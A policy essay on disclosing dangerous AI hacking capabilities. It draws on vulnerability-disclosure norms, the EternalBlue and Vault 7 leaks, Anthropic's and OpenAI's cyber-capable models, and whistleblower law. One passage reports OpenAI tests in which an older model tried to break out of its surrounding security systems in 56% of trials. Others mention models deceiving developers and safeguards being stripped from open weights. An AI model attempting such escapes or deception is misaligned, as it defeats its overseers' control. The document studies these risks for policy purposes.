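The researchers who found the gap in DNA screening borrowed their method from computer security, where people have argued for decades about how to handle knowledge of a weakness. Most of them now favour coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the danger, then tells the public later or in less detail. This practice suits single software flaws, but intelligence agencies have lost whole collections of hacking tools, and AI companies now have models that can find thousands of flaws.

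### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program used by many hospitals that would let an intruder read patients' records. She reports it privately to the maker, with enough detail for its engineers to confirm the flaw, and sets a deadline after which she will publish whether or not they have acted. The engineers write a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw, and send it to the hospitals. The researcher gives the hospitals time to install the patch, then publishes the details. By convention, the deadline is 90 days and the wait after the patch's release is about 45 days, according to the first progress report on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). If the maker doesn't answer, she can ask an outside coordinator to contact it.

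In the early years there were no consistent rules for disclosing security flaws. Researchers sometimes published at once, makers sometimes denied that a flaw existed, and users suffered, as four Comcast employees recall in an essay for Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme. Companies often treated researchers as attackers. Carnegie Mellon University set up a coordination centre in the late 1980s, and that centre and similar bodies gradually turned good practice into international standards. Both sides had reason to accept the standards, because makers got time to repair their products and researchers got legal protection and, later, rewards for the flaws they reported. The deadline for publication also mattered, because a maker has little reason to spend money on a flaw that nobody else knows about.

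Publishing a flaw still helps attackers, and so does releasing a patch, which hints at the flaw it repairs. The security company Mandiant estimated that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. These figures cover only the flaws that attackers used, which are a minority of those published. But a hospital that takes a month to install an important patch can no longer count on installing it before attacks begin.

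AI is shortening the schedule further. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets new rules for disclosing flaws the company finds in other people's software.

| Step | Reports sent before January 2027 | Reports sent from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a serious flaw | 90 days after the report | 30 days |
| Publish any other flaw | 90 days after the report | 45 days |
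| Turn to a coordinator if the maker is silent | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publish full details once a patch exists | 45 days after the patch | 30 days |
| Publish a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic gives two reasons for shortening its disclosure deadline: AI models can now help to write patches, and a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, counterfactual possession has risen, so keeping a flaw secret for three months offers less protection than it used to. Anthropic will still negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as the programs that run power stations. A shorter deadline doesn't guarantee a faster repair, however. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) notes that some serious flaws had already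 passed the old deadline without being published.

### EternalBlue

The American National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool, EternalBlue, that used it to break into computers. Former officials told *The Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years, and that staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. The agency kept the flaw secret because the tool produced so much intelligence.

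In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had somehow obtained from the NSA. In January 2017 it advertised a list of tools for Windows. The NSA then reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published the tools themselves, including EternalBlue.

Four weeks later somebody built EternalBlue into WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts, and hospitals and doctors cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Common estimates of the worldwide damage range from $4 billion to $8 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

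On 27 June a second program, NotPetya, used EternalBlue to spread. It destroyed data in Ukraine and then at companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, and the American government blamed the Russian military. NotPetya also spread in other ways, so EternalBlue can't account for all of the damage.

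Nobody has publicly established who took the tools from the NSA. An insider may have leaked them, foreign hackers may have stolen them, or an NSA operator may have left them somewhere exposed. Harold Martin, a contractor, pleaded guilty in 2019 to a charge over secret files he hoarded at home, but prosecutors never accused him of supplying the Shadow Brokers. The case is therefore evidence of what leaked tools can do, but not of how insiders behave. The NSA may also have lost control of some related tools before the leak. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used versions of them from March 2016, perhaps after capturing them during an American attack.

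A patch against EternalBlue was available a month before the leak and two months before WannaCry, but most of the victims had not installed it. The patch was of little use to hospitals that had not updated their computers or that still ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer routinely patched.

### Vault 7

The source of the second large leak of 2017 was Joshua Schulte, a programmer in the hacking unit of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). He copied a huge archive of the unit's work in 2016, after quarrelling with colleagues and managers, and gave it to WikiLeaks, which began to publish it in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. WikiLeaks said its source wanted a public debate about the power of cyberweapons, while prosecutors said he wanted revenge. A jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes, including possession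 of child abuse images.

WikiLeaks published nearly 9,000 documents and files in the first batch, mainly manuals and developers' notes. It removed names and the addresses of the computers involved, and said it would hold back working cyberweapons until people had agreed how to make them safe. Julian Assange, its founder, offered to give technology companies the technical details first. Talks with the companies went slowly, partly because their lawyers were nervous about receiving classified material.

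The manuals alone helped at least one defender. Cisco, which makes network equipment, studied them and found a serious flaw in more than 300 of its switch models. It publicly warned customers within two weeks but did not release a fix until May, which gave attackers time to look for the flaw as well.

Although WikiLeaks withheld some material, later in 2017 it published the source code of several CIA programs, including Hive, which the agency used to control computers it had already broken into. WikiLeaks said this code contained no undisclosed security flaws. Five years later, Chinese security researchers caught an unknown attacker using a program adapted from Hive.

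An internal CIA review found that the unit had cared more about building weapons than about protecting them. According to the review, if a foreign state had stolen the archive and published nothing, the agency might still not have known. Publication therefore helped the CIA in one way, by revealing the theft so that the agency could replace the tools it had lost.

### Knowing about a tool and having it

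The Shadow Brokers disclosed the same tools twice, first by name and then in full. After the January list, hackers knew that the NSA had ways into Windows and that somebody was selling them, but no large attack is known to have followed. Microsoft wrote its patch in those months, so knowing that the tools had leaked seems to have helped defenders more than attackers. WannaCry came only after the files were free to download. North Korea's hackers were skilled enough to use EternalBlue but had apparently not built anything like it, which puts them in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

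Vault 7 fits the same pattern, because most of what WikiLeaks published described tools without supplying them, and nothing on the scale of WannaCry resulted. In both cases, though, the existence of the capabilities was already largely known, since Edward Snowden's disclosures had shown in 2013 that American agencies broke into computers on a large scale. Revealing an unexpected capability could help attackers more. Cisco also found a flaw using the published descriptions, and a criminal could in principle have done the same.

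In the hypothetical case, the employee's test figure resembles the January list, while the model's weights, or the attack programs it wrote, resemble the April release.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced

On 7 April 2026, less than two weeks after the accidental leak of its draft blog post, Anthropic officially announced Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model to selected defenders rather than selling it to the public, under a scheme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that the company could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the top level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that the model had reached that level.

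| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | The capability, test scores, and three examples of old flaws that makers had already patched | The capability, the definition of the Critical level, test scores, and the safeguards |
| Withheld | The model itself, and the details of flaws without a patch | The most advanced hacking functions, and the details of newly found flaws |
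| Early access | Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others | A small group of testers, then vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue |

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI published the August statement the day after its staff concluded that they couldn't rule out this level of capability, saying it wanted to be open with the public and with security experts. Defenders learned of this very early, but they had nothing specific to repair. By contrast, many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the official announcement.

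Anthropic worried most that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into complete attacks as well as find them, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. On the day of the announcement, its staff published technical details only for flaws that makers had repaired, in Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. For many other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from a document. In practice, nobody can recover the document from the hash or produce a different document with the same hash. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can use the hashes to check that it had them in April.

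An insider could do the same by publishing the hash of the test report. A regulator who later obtained the report could then confirm that nobody had altered it since the hash was published, but the hash would not prove that the tests were sound.

OpenAI also disclosed results about loss of control. It set traps to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. With the usual safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This was good news about a product OpenAI was about to sell, and outsiders would learn more if companies published such figures when they were bad.

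### Did the warnings help defenders?

Anthropic said in May that its partners with early access had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. In October, Anthropic put its partners' total at no fewer than 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that these figures come from only 33 organisations. Together with Anthropic, they had so far released just over 9,300 patches, equal to about 7% of the flaws that they and Anthropic had found.

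Volunteers who maintain open-source software have had a harder time. Anthropic scanned more than a thousand open-source projects and by late May had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies that used a publicly available Anthropic model to check their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, since they didn't have to persuade volunteers to do the work.

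VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found that Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source projects by 2 November but only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because VulnCheck counted 442 officially catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. And in May, at least, Anthropic had passed only a small share of its findings to maintainers, who couldn't fix flaws they hadn't been told about. Even so, Anthropic agrees that finding flaws was the easy part, and wrote in October that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

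Nearly all of these benefits came from access to the model, not from the announcement. Mozilla could have repaired its 271 flaws even if the public had never heard of Mythos. The effect of the publicity is harder to measure, but the news reached people whom neither company had chosen. Within days, Thailand's national computer emergency team passed on OpenAI's conclusion about Astra and told administrators to prepare for a change in AI-driven attacks (ThaiCERT, *Preparing for Impact*, 2026). Nobody has shown how many of them then did anything differently.

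### Did they draw attackers or spur rivals?

There is no public evidence that either company's announcement caused an attack. Criminals who read about Mythos couldn't use it, and they already knew that AI could help with hacking. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. The low number could equally be a sign of success, because many of those flaws had patches before attackers heard of them.

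OpenAI's rival model GPT-5.5 also came out in April. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models. GPT-5.5 came out too soon after Anthropic's announcement to have been a response to it, so the announcement did not give away a secret to OpenAI.

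The announcement may have had more influence in China. In August the developer Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, claimed that its model GLM-5.3 rivalled a later version of Mythos in cyber defence, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Anthropic had evidently become the standard to match. Zhipu also postponed the release of the model's weights, citing safety. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly done this before. Rivals may therefore have copied some of Anthropic's caution as well as its ambition, though nobody outside Zhipu can say how much the announcement influenced either.

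### The charge of marketing

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". He complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically and that the company had withheld the details while asking for trust. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. VulnCheck also wondered whether the project was mostly a marketing campaign.

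Some of the company's claims looked weaker after outsiders examined them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes 27 published flaws that had independent severity ratings. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, but the independent ratings agreed on only one. In a test that Anthropic designed and ran, Mythos turned known flaws in Firefox into working attacks in 181 of 250 attempts, compared with two for the previous model. But the test left out several of the browser's normal protections, and nobody has independently repeated it.

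Other evidence supports Anthropic. Outside security firms checked 1,900 of the model's findings and confirmed about nine in ten, although the findings they checked may have been the most promising ones. AISI, which has no products to sell, counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured. This partly reconciles Schneier's view with the company's, because Mythos was ahead when Anthropic announced it but had close competition within weeks. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, defended the decision to give the software industry time to prepare.

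Anthropic's warning about Mythos could be true even though it was good for business. The company got enormous publicity and planned to charge partners for the model once their free credits ran out. But it also gave up general sales of its best model for a time, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development. Those decisions were expensive, which suggests that the warnings weren't only advertising. Anthropic could also let Apple and Microsoft check its warning by using the model, which an employee who issued the same warning couldn't do.

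### How long does the head start last?

Early access helps defenders only until attackers can get a similar model. AISI calls this period preparation time. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long it lasts. It compared two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models.

The institute gave each model 70 short hacking exercises of varying difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The institute also tested the models on simulated company networks, one of which requires 32 steps in the right order and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro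 did worse.

AISI concluded that the two open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It trusts its results on simulated networks less because it has only a few of them, and they lack the active defenders and alarms of a real company. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may be slightly better than the results suggest. Price is unlikely to hold attackers back, since a long run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

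AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict how soon open models would match April's jump. Later that summer, it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested another open model, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. After GLM-5.3 came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* on 29 September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after Anthropic's announcement. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites a comparison in which GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

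Blanco also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted in early October that nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks is some reason to think that criminals need more than a capable model to do great harm, although a month is a short time and victims often don't learn which tools an intruder used.

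All of these estimates measure the time between two public releases. An insider may learn of a capability weeks or months before its release, so she probably has somewhat longer than four to seven months before anyone can download an equivalent. That is plenty of time to fix one flaw, but too little to work through tens of thousands of findings at the rate open-source maintainers have managed so far.

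### A skill has no single patch

When a hospital's software has a flaw, its maker can fix it, and once hospitals have installed the patch, publishing the details does them little harm. There is no similar fix for a model's ability to find flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes Mythos Preview's hacking skill as a direct result of its general ability to understand and change complex software. Its developer can't remove that skill without making the model worse at ordinary programming. Even if software makers repair every flaw the model has found so far, it can look for more. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the customs of computer security would suit AI largely for this reason.

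The closest thing to a patch is for a developer to train its model to refuse harmful requests and to block users who persist, but this is only a partial fix. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its rules, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such safeguards protect only the model that has them. AISI notes that people who download open weights can often remove the safeguards easily, and that the developer can't withdraw the copies. Promising to publish after a fixed number of days therefore makes little sense for a capability, since the danger may never pass.

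Defenders can still prepare without knowing what the next flaw will be. Anthropic advises them to install patches faster, require more than a password to log in, and keep good records of network activity. The employee could give a hospital the same advice and explain why it has become urgent.

The most useful thing a developer can offer defenders is the model itself, and so far developers have mostly decided who gets it. The Aspen Digital essay argues that they shouldn't decide alone, because no company knows every system the public depends on, and because the companies they choose gain an advantage over competitors. Its Comcast authors have an obvious interest in wider access, but the problem they describe is real. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access that security teams can apply for. The highest is for testing systems such as power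 grids and air traffic control, and Anthropic vets those applicants with the American government.

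## Can telling only the authorities give the warning without the hazard?

An insider who reports to the authorities in confidence can alert people with the power to act without informing criminals or rival companies. But while Anthropic gave defenders its Mythos Preview model, an employee acting without her company can't do the same. She needs somewhere to send her report, and the people there have to understand it and pass it on.

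### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a system for this in the United States. They interviewed 66 experts and based the system's outline on how researchers report software flaws. They use "dual-use capabilities" to mean dangerous capabilities, some of which are also useful for defence.

The finder is whoever first notices such a capability, whether the developer, an evaluator the developer has hired, an independent researcher or a government tester. The coordinator is an office, preferably in government, that receives reports, sorts them and passes on the serious ones. The defenders are government agencies, AI companies and others who can reduce the harm, such as the makers of synthetic DNA.

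The finder tells the developer and the coordinator first. The coordinator identifies the kind of danger and alerts the responsible agency, which can bring in other agencies and companies. Everyone else learns later, if at all. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the information becomes public.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders have this time only if attackers don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. A newspaper report removes only the first protection, while theft of the weights removes the second and usually the first as well. A public warning therefore does most harm when attackers can already get a model with the capability. For loss of control, the developer must also still be able to contain its model.

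By one estimate, an office with 15 staff and about $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually. Most would come from the five to ten leading developers, with a few from employees and testers acting as whistleblowers, and perhaps many less reliable ones from the public. If the definition of a dangerous capability stayed vague, companies might report everything to avoid blame and overwhelm the office.

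### Why finders keep quiet

Companies fear that a government office will leak their trade secrets or that a bad result will damage their reputation. They also hesitate to warn each other, because sharing test results might breach competition law.

Some finders could break the law by checking or reporting what they found. If a model works out nuclear weapons secrets, a person who receives or passes on the answer could face charges under the Atomic Energy Act. To prove that a model can design an illegal drug, a tester might have to make the drug. O'Brien and colleagues also noted that employees had no whistleblower protection for such reports in 2024, that many had signed non-disclosure agreements, and that the government had no obvious place to receive a voluntary report.

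*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter version of the proposal, warned that a researcher with nobody to tell might publish the details of a hacking capability online, or that a company worried about liability might tell no one. A trusted office could prevent some of these careless disclosures and harmful silences.

### A cyber case from start to finish

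O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented case very close to that of the hypothetical employee. Partway through training, a leading developer tests its model and finds that the model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure without help. The developer reports this to the coordinator, which passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA helps protect American infrastructure from hackers.

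CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile the developer tightens security around the model and restricts its use. Over the following months, federal agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in power, water and other systems, which the owners then fix. The government also requires developers to protect their models better against theft. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

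The story makes some generous assumptions. Defenders are assumed to get a full year, which is longer than open models have recently needed to catch up in hacking. Infrastructure owners are assumed to fix the major flaws in time, which open-source maintainers have not managed with the flaws Mythos found. Most importantly for an insider, the developer is assumed to report itself. In the employee's case, the managers have not decided what to do, so nothing happens unless she starts the process.

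The public plays no part in this scenario. That is fine if everything goes as described, but a citizen could not tell this outcome from one in which CISA filed the report and did nothing.

### What exists in December 2026

Most of the organizations needed to find dangerous AI capabilities already exist. Developers test their own models, METR and others test them from outside, and Britain and the United States have government testers. Many of the organizations needed to defend against those capabilities exist too, though in 2024 O'Brien and colleagues found no agency clearly responsible for dangers such as a model that deceives its developer.

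No federal coordinator is in place. The proposal built on Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, which required developers to report certain test results to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau received reports but was neither assigned nor staffed to distribute them widely. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting requirement, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

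Congress has not replaced it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers report safety incidents and submit to independent review, but it was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

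Those state laws cover part of the coordinator's role, but mainly for incidents. California's SB 53 (full text in the legal database AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

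The employee's test result is not a critical safety incident under California law, because nobody has suffered harm and the model has not deceived its developer. The company must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal models, normally every three months, but it writes the summary itself. Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted the government to hear about capabilities because incident reports come too late to prevent the incidents.

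### Whom the law protects

Since the duty to report falls on companies, an employee who reports on her own depends on laws against retaliation, which vary widely. New York's RAISE Act has no such protection of its own, so staff there rely on section 740 of the state's labour law. The EU's AI Act applies the general Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to breaches of the Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, labour law | EU, AI Act and Directive | Federal bill |
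|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force; the RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027 | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Not passed |
| Who can report | Employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, volunteers and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
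| To whom | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Supervisors and public bodies | The employer, national authorities, EU bodies | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| About what | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security against theft |
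| Confidentiality | Closed to public-records requests, but the state may pass reports on | No promise | Authorities must protect the reporter's identity | No rule |
| Press or public | Not protected | Not protected | Protected under conditions | Not mentioned |

Under California's definition, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The employee could argue that her company's model fits, since it broke into networks without help. But if a criminal supervised every step of the model's attack, the danger might fall outside the definition.

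Of the forty people who have seen her test results, perhaps only the safety testers have jobs that qualify them for SB 53's whistleblower protections. The legislature removed contractors from these protections before passing the law, according to a California Legislature analysis. An engineer who only read the results would have to use California's older whistleblower law, which covers all employees but only for reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 helps a little by forbidding developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the engineer could then report.

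Large developers in California must also let these safety staff report anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on the investigation, and tell the directors about reports every quarter. If a complaint is about an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. Reporting internally seems a useful first step for the employee, since it reveals nothing outside the company and records when the directors were told.

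Trade-secret law is a separate obstacle. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an analysis by a legal research institute, explains that federal law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. A capability can be extremely dangerous without breaking any law, so this protection may not apply. An employee can still describe the danger without revealing the secret, which is also safer if the secret is a training method.

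The federal bill would cover more people. U.S. senators of both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In late September 2026 its main sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

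Under the U.S. Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double her lost pay, and her employer couldn't make her sign these rights away. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than of the danger itself. This wording could weaken the protection, because the employee might have to show both that the model was dangerous and that her managers had handled it badly, and the company could answer with any response, even a weak one.

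### When the law protects going public

None of the American provisions in the table protects an employee who goes to the press. The EU's Whistleblower Directive does, on conditions set out in its Article 15. It protects public disclosure in any of these situations:

- The person first reported to an authority, either directly or after telling the employer, and nobody took appropriate action within the time allowed. An authority has three months, or six in justified cases.
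- The person reasonably believes the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- The person reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or is unlikely to work, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

Suppose the employee worked in Paris and her company planned to release the model without taking the precautions the AI Act requires. If she told the EU's AI Office on 1 March and it did nothing, she could go public on 1 June, or on 1 September if the case justified the longer period. If the company planned to publish the weights within a week, she could probably go public at once, since nobody could recall them afterwards.

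The EU Whistleblower Directive indirectly guards against information hazards, because it frees people from liability for breaking confidentiality only if they had reasonable grounds to think that what they revealed was necessary to expose a breach of the law. An employee could hardly claim that about a list of unrepaired flaws, and certainly not about a model's weights. The Directive also leaves each country's rules on classified information in place. An employee in San Francisco can write to the AI Office too, but the Directive is unlikely to protect her job.

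Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add similar conditions to the federal bill, with classified information excluded. They argue that the present text forces an insider either to keep to official channels that may not work or to go public and lose all protection. LawAI is more worried that a law protecting public disclosures too broadly could help criminals or foreign powers copy a dangerous capability.

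A law could combine the two positions, because the European conditions mostly concern when a person may go public, while LawAI worries about what she reveals. Once the authorities have failed to act, the law could protect her for saying publicly that a model can break into most well-defended networks, but never for publishing the method.

### Reports can leak

Every confidential report creates another copy of the secret, in an office that thieves then have reason to attack. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system at CISA, which O'Brien and colleagues list as a possible home for the coordinator. The system held security assessments of American chemical plants. CISA found no evidence of theft, but it warned the plants that summer that the hackers might have had access to the assessments. The NSA's loss of EternalBlue shows how bad the result can be when the stolen material is a working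 tool.

The best protection is to send less information. O'Brien and colleagues want the coordinator to grade information by sensitivity, maintain extremely strong security and collect only the minimum it needs to sort reports. Most recipients don't need the dangerous part. The employee can tell the coordinator that the model got into fourteen of twenty networks, give the title of the test report and say who holds it. Government testers can then examine the model on the company's premises, so the list of flaws never has to leave the building.

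Tiered access gives each later recipient only the details it needs. Cleared specialists at CISA might see the full test logs, a software maker only the flaws in its own product, and a hospital only the advice on what to repair. SB 53 requires something like this for developers' summaries of internal risk, which the Office of Emergency Services may show only to staff with a specific need. It is looser with employees' reports, which the state can send to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. An employee should assume that other officials will read her report.

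### The government may want the capability

A government that learns of a powerful hacking model may keep quiet and use it for spying, as the NSA did with the EternalBlue exploit. Governments are also customers of AI companies. By 2024 an American agency was using a version of GPT-4 on an isolated network for national security work, according to a report that O'Brien and colleagues cite.

California's SB 53 probably doesn't protect an employee who tells the Attorney General she thinks the military will use the model lawfully but recklessly. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, and the act doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

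O'Brien and colleagues want a coordinator that no single party controls. They also suggest that the government give other countries credible signs that it won't turn a capability into a weapon. American agencies already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide together whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for their own use. Kraprayoon and colleagues count this process among the existing parts of an early warning system. The process is not very reassuring, because some version of it existed while the NSA was holding on to EternalBlue.

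A stronger safeguard is to send the report to several recipients with different interests. An intelligence agency can't quietly keep a capability for itself if CISA and a congressional committee heard about it on the same day. But each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so this works best when the report leaves out the method.

A government's interest in using a dangerous model is less of a hazard when the danger is loss of control. A model that deceives its operators is a poor weapon, so officials who want to use it have reason to want it fixed.

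### Nothing happens, and nobody knows

The authorities may also do nothing. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. SB 53 gives it no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. The Attorney General can sue large developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

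Outsiders would have trouble noticing such a failure. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must each publish an annual report, but these reports will give anonymised totals and omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Readers might learn that the Attorney General reviewed nine reports from employees without learning that one of them described a model that could break into hospital computer systems. Pasechnik's information about the Soviet biological weapons programme likewise stayed secret for years.

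A publication deadline could push governments to act, as it does software makers. A public summary would replace the technical details, and might state the kind of capability, whether the government had confirmed it, and which defenders still had work to do. O'Brien and colleagues also discuss deadlines, but for developers to report to the government. They cite a law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours.

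Since no patch ends the danger, the length of the deadline is partly arbitrary. The Directive's three months seems about right for hacking. If AISI's estimate of four to seven months holds, the public would have some time to prepare before open models usually catch up. Six months would often be too late. For a capability with no foreseeable defence, such as help with a new pathogen, even a summary might do more harm than good. In that case, a second authority should check the first one's decision to stay silent.

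LawAI suggests a hotline or a designated office, and notes that companies would worry less about their secrets if this were the only protected channel. That would reduce leaks, but insiders would have no other protected way to report if the office failed to act. A single official could then block a warning for the whole country, which is the veto problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg identified.

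### One state's regulator is another state's rival

"The authorities" usually means the authorities of one country. California's SB 53 protects employees who report to the state's Attorney General or to a federal authority, and the federal bill would protect reports to American officials. Neither covers a report to a foreign regulator. But the hospitals that need a warning are all over the world, and the EU's AI Office has its own duty to protect Europeans from American models.

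If Chinese intelligence learned of a secret report from an American laboratory to the American government, the Chinese government might see it as news of a weapon and speed up its own work, as the Soviet Union sped up its atomic bomb project after Hiroshima. And if an insider at a Chinese laboratory tells only her own government, nobody in Europe or America can prepare.

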